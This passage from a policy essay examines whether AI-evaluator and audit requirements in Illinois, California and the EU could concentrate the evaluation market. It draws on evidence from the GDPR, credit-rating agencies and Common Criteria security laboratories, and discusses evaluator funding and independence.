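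The compute thresholds will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of audits will grow more slowly, because one developer may own many of these models and only companies above the revenue threshold need an audit.

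### Where the duties conflict

The Commission can order a developer to switch off any logging that could record its tests. Illinois requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights, and many will probably rely on access logs for this. Those developers would need an exception for the Commission or another safeguard, such as encrypted logs that neither the developer nor the Commission could open alone.

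Publication rules also differ. An Illinois developer has 30 days to publish its auditor's report, with redactions. An expert working for the Commission must keep business secrets confidential, so an evaluator who discovers a weakness during that work might be unable to mention it in an Illinois audit of the same company.

A developer may also have to pay for similar work twice. Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal law but has no such provision for California or EU law. California's agency must accept suitable reports from elsewhere when practicable.

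The EU's rules for evaluators are unfinished. The European Commission is consulting experts on independence and qualification requirements, and the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether public qualification tiers would be useful, who might grade evaluators, and how to count work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements. Counting this work would help organisations that developers already trust, but ignoring it would penalise evaluators whose best work is secret. A practical test open to any applicant would partly avoid this problem, because newcomers could show their skill without a developer's invitation.

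### What the GDPR did to small vendors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is a common example of regulation that helped large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. It compared the websites' choices for EU visitors before and after enforcement began.

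They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

concentration = the sum of each company's squared market share

Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 contracts. The index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If websites cancel ten contracts with the smallest vendor, the shares become 56%, 33% and 11%, and the index rises by 14% to about 0.43, although no vendor has won a new contract.

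Something similar happened after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, websites' use of outside vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

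The GDPR is the most plausible cause because the change came suddenly in the week enforcement began, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause. The study therefore supports a limited version of the compliance-cost argument, in which a strict rule can quickly push customers towards well-known suppliers but the shift may not last.

The GDPR may have done more lasting damage to entry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the law caused about a third of them to leave and halved the entry of new ones. Some of the missing apps may have been worthless or careless with data, but the paper predicted that users would lose some valuable ones too. A study that looked only at the market shares of existing companies would have missed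 this loss.

The GDPR evidence probably applies better to evaluators than to developers. A website could be fined for using a careless vendor, so a well-known vendor was the safer choice. A developer legally required to have an audit may likewise choose a well-known auditor because a regulator is less likely to question it. Small developers, by contrast, have an exemption in Illinois that the GDPR didn't give small websites.

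Suppose an Illinois audit costs $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. If the smaller company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the audit would take a tenth of that profit. This is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than in the earlier example, where a $3 million interface took 60% of the profit of a company with $50 million in revenue. A company just below the threshold would avoid the cost, though few companies would turn down much business to save $5 million.

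Illinois also caps the fine for refusing an audit at $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $5 million audit would cost more than either fine, so reputation and customers' demands may influence developers more than the penalty does.

Evaluation vendors may also recover more slowly than web vendors did. A website can add a small vendor back with a few lines of code, but an evaluator that loses its only large client may have to dismiss specialists who are hard to replace.

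### How recognition protected the credit-rating agencies

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using private credit ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, so that brokers couldn't shop for flattering ratings from obscure agencies. The first agencies it recognized were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

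The SEC had no formal published criteria for recognizing a rating agency. Its staff considered each request individually and gave the most weight to whether investors already used the agency's ratings widely. New agencies struggled to gain that acceptance without recognition. The SEC recognized four more agencies between 1982 and the early 1990s, but mergers had reduced the total to three again by 2000.

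Egan-Jones, a small rating agency paid by investors, waited about ten years for recognition. Meanwhile, the three recognised agencies all rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in December 2001.

Congress made it easier for credit rating agencies to enter the market in 2006. An agency generally needed three years in business and statements from ten large investors that used its ratings, and the SEC had to respond to applications within a deadline. Ten agencies had registered by 2008. But the three leaders still accounted for about 97% of outstanding ratings in 2010, and their share was still roughly 95% over a decade later. Investors knew the leaders' ratings, and many investment rules named them. Smaller agencies did better in some newer markets, such as certain asset-backed securities.

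Protecting credit rating agencies from competition didn't make their ratings reliable. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. More competition didn't reliably improve ratings either. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, its larger competitors' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default. Companies chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency could attract customers by being lenient.

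Admitting more AI evaluators could cause the same problem if developers choose their own. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. For example, a regulator could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified ones. Small evaluators would then get work without having to impress a developer, and no evaluator could win more work by being lenient.

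California has avoided the SEC's original mistake by requiring its agency to publish its criteria. The circular requirement could still return if regulators insist on experience with frontier models, because developers largely decide who can get that experience.

### What happened with security laboratories

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory generally needs accreditation as a testing laboratory and approval from a national certification body to enter the market. The product's manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. The national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

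Around 30 countries recognise certificates under a shared agreement. Since 2014 the agreement has generally covered only fairly basic evaluations, unless countries have agreed on detailed requirements for a type of product. Some European countries recognise more demanding evaluations under a separate arrangement.

Mutual recognition helps small evaluators most. Suppose accreditation costs $200,000 in each of four jurisdictions:

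| Evaluator's annual budget | Four separate accreditations | One accreditation that all four accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 40% | 10% |
| $50 million | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The small evaluator probably could not afford all four. It would have to give up some markets or work as a subcontractor for a larger firm. Illinois would allow subcontracting, because an auditor may employ or contract with the necessary technical experts.

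Mutual recognition also lets manufacturers look for the most lenient laboratory in any participating country. The national bodies' reviews reduce this risk only if they are equally strict.

Several dozen laboratories work under Common Criteria, so the market is much less concentrated than the market for credit ratings. There are no official market shares by revenue, and counting laboratories overstates the number of independent competitors because international testing groups have bought several of them. SGS acquired Brightsight, Intertek owns Acumen Security and EWA-Canada, and Applus+ owns jtsec and Lightship Security.

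Many laboratories can also miss the same flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University announced that certified Infineon chips had been generating weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab described another weakness in Infineon's products that had gone unnoticed for 14 years, despite about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

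Those evaluations were evidently not 80 independent chances of finding the flaw, perhaps because the laboratories used similar methods and relied on earlier results. California's law lets AI evaluators propose their own methods, which reduces the risk that they will all miss the same flaw.

Slow evaluation could be a greater problem for AI. A Common Criteria evaluation can take a year or more, by which time the manufacturer may have released a newer version of the product. A similar process for AI would often certify a model that its developer had already replaced.

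### Who is paying the evaluators

AI evaluation is growing too quickly to show clear narrowing yet. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reports. The commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual income hasn't necessarily grown fivefold.

Newcomers can raise money too. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its success is limited evidence that new safety evaluators can find funding, because customers have a direct reason to pay for industry-specific test results, whereas a test for scheming mostly benefits the public.

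Audit laws could shift work towards evaluators that accept developers' money. Illinois allows developers to pay their auditors. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from several of the companies, according to MINT Research. To do Illinois audits, these groups would need donors to fund work that their competitors could charge for.

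Refusing payment doesn't remove the developer's influence either. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, although METR approved the final text.

A pooled fund would let AI companies pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. In the Tech Policy Press proposal, the largest AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. In 2025, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company, or $60 million to $300 million from six companies. Even the lower total is close to what METR raised in total over six months.

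Such a fund could support many small evaluators, but it would also be the market's most important customer. If it kept choosing the same few organisations, it would entrench them more than any single developer could. Under the proposal, assessors would rotate between companies. This would stop them from becoming too close to one developer but wouldn't by itself bring in new assessors. The fund could reserve part of its budget for organisations it hadn't paid before.

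### Accenture's appointment

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide.

Anthropic said it was funding the work because of its "importance and urgency". It acknowledged that there were no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund the evaluators. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources.

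These are good reasons to pay an evaluator while no fund exists, but they don't explain why Anthropic picked a business partner. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers, and Accenture seems to fail that condition.

Accenture is large enough to survive easily without Anthropic's evaluation fees, so it may be harder to intimidate than a small non-profit. The greater concern is that its other business with Anthropic would suffer if an evaluation made customers distrust Claude. Tech Policy Press compares this kind of conflict of interest to Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other services. Accenture and Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by publishing how much each earns from the evaluation and from the partnership.

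It is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic under the Illinois law. The law bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define the term. A joint business group might not count if neither company owns part of the other. California's registration law is broader and covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

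Strict independence rules would exclude some of the largest firms, because many consultancies also sell AI services. Expensive security rules would mainly exclude the smallest evaluators. A law with both could leave only a few well-funded specialists such as METR, and several of those don't accept payment from developers. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the independence rules strict and paying for secure facilities that small evaluators can share.

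### How to tell whether the market is narrowing

Some of the necessary figures will soon be public. From 2029, California's registry will show how many auditors enter and leave. Illinois audit reports must list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, which should let readers work out each firm's market share.

| Figure | Sign of narrowing | Another possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
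| Entrants | Fewer evaluators complete their first assessment each year | Developers need fewer assessments |
| Audit prices | The fee per working day rises steadily | Audits require scarcer skills |
| Market shares | The same few owners do a growing share of the work | They do better work |
| Refusals of access | Developers refuse small evaluators more often than large ones for similar requests | Small evaluators have weaker security |

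Audit fees will be the hardest to find, because Illinois doesn't require the auditor's report to disclose them. Researchers would also need the number of working days, since a more expensive audit may be more thorough. For the smallest companies above the revenue threshold, they should also compare the fee with profit.

Market shares will be unreliable at first because there will be so few audits. If three auditors split ten audits five, three and two, the concentration index is 0.38. If the largest then wins one contract from the smallest, the index rises 21% to 0.46. That is a bigger increase than Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found across 27,000 websites, but it could result from one developer's decision. Several years of figures would be more informative, and researchers should count subsidiaries of the same company as one auditor.

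The logs of hours and delays described earlier could supply the number of refusals if they also recorded each evaluator's size and the reason for every refusal. Comparing similar requests matters because large evaluators may ask for more sensitive access and so be refused more often.

The counting would have to start in 2027, before the Illinois audits begin. Without figures from before the law, researchers couldn't tell whether the audits had changed the market or it was already changing, which is the same difficulty as with car repairs and open banking.
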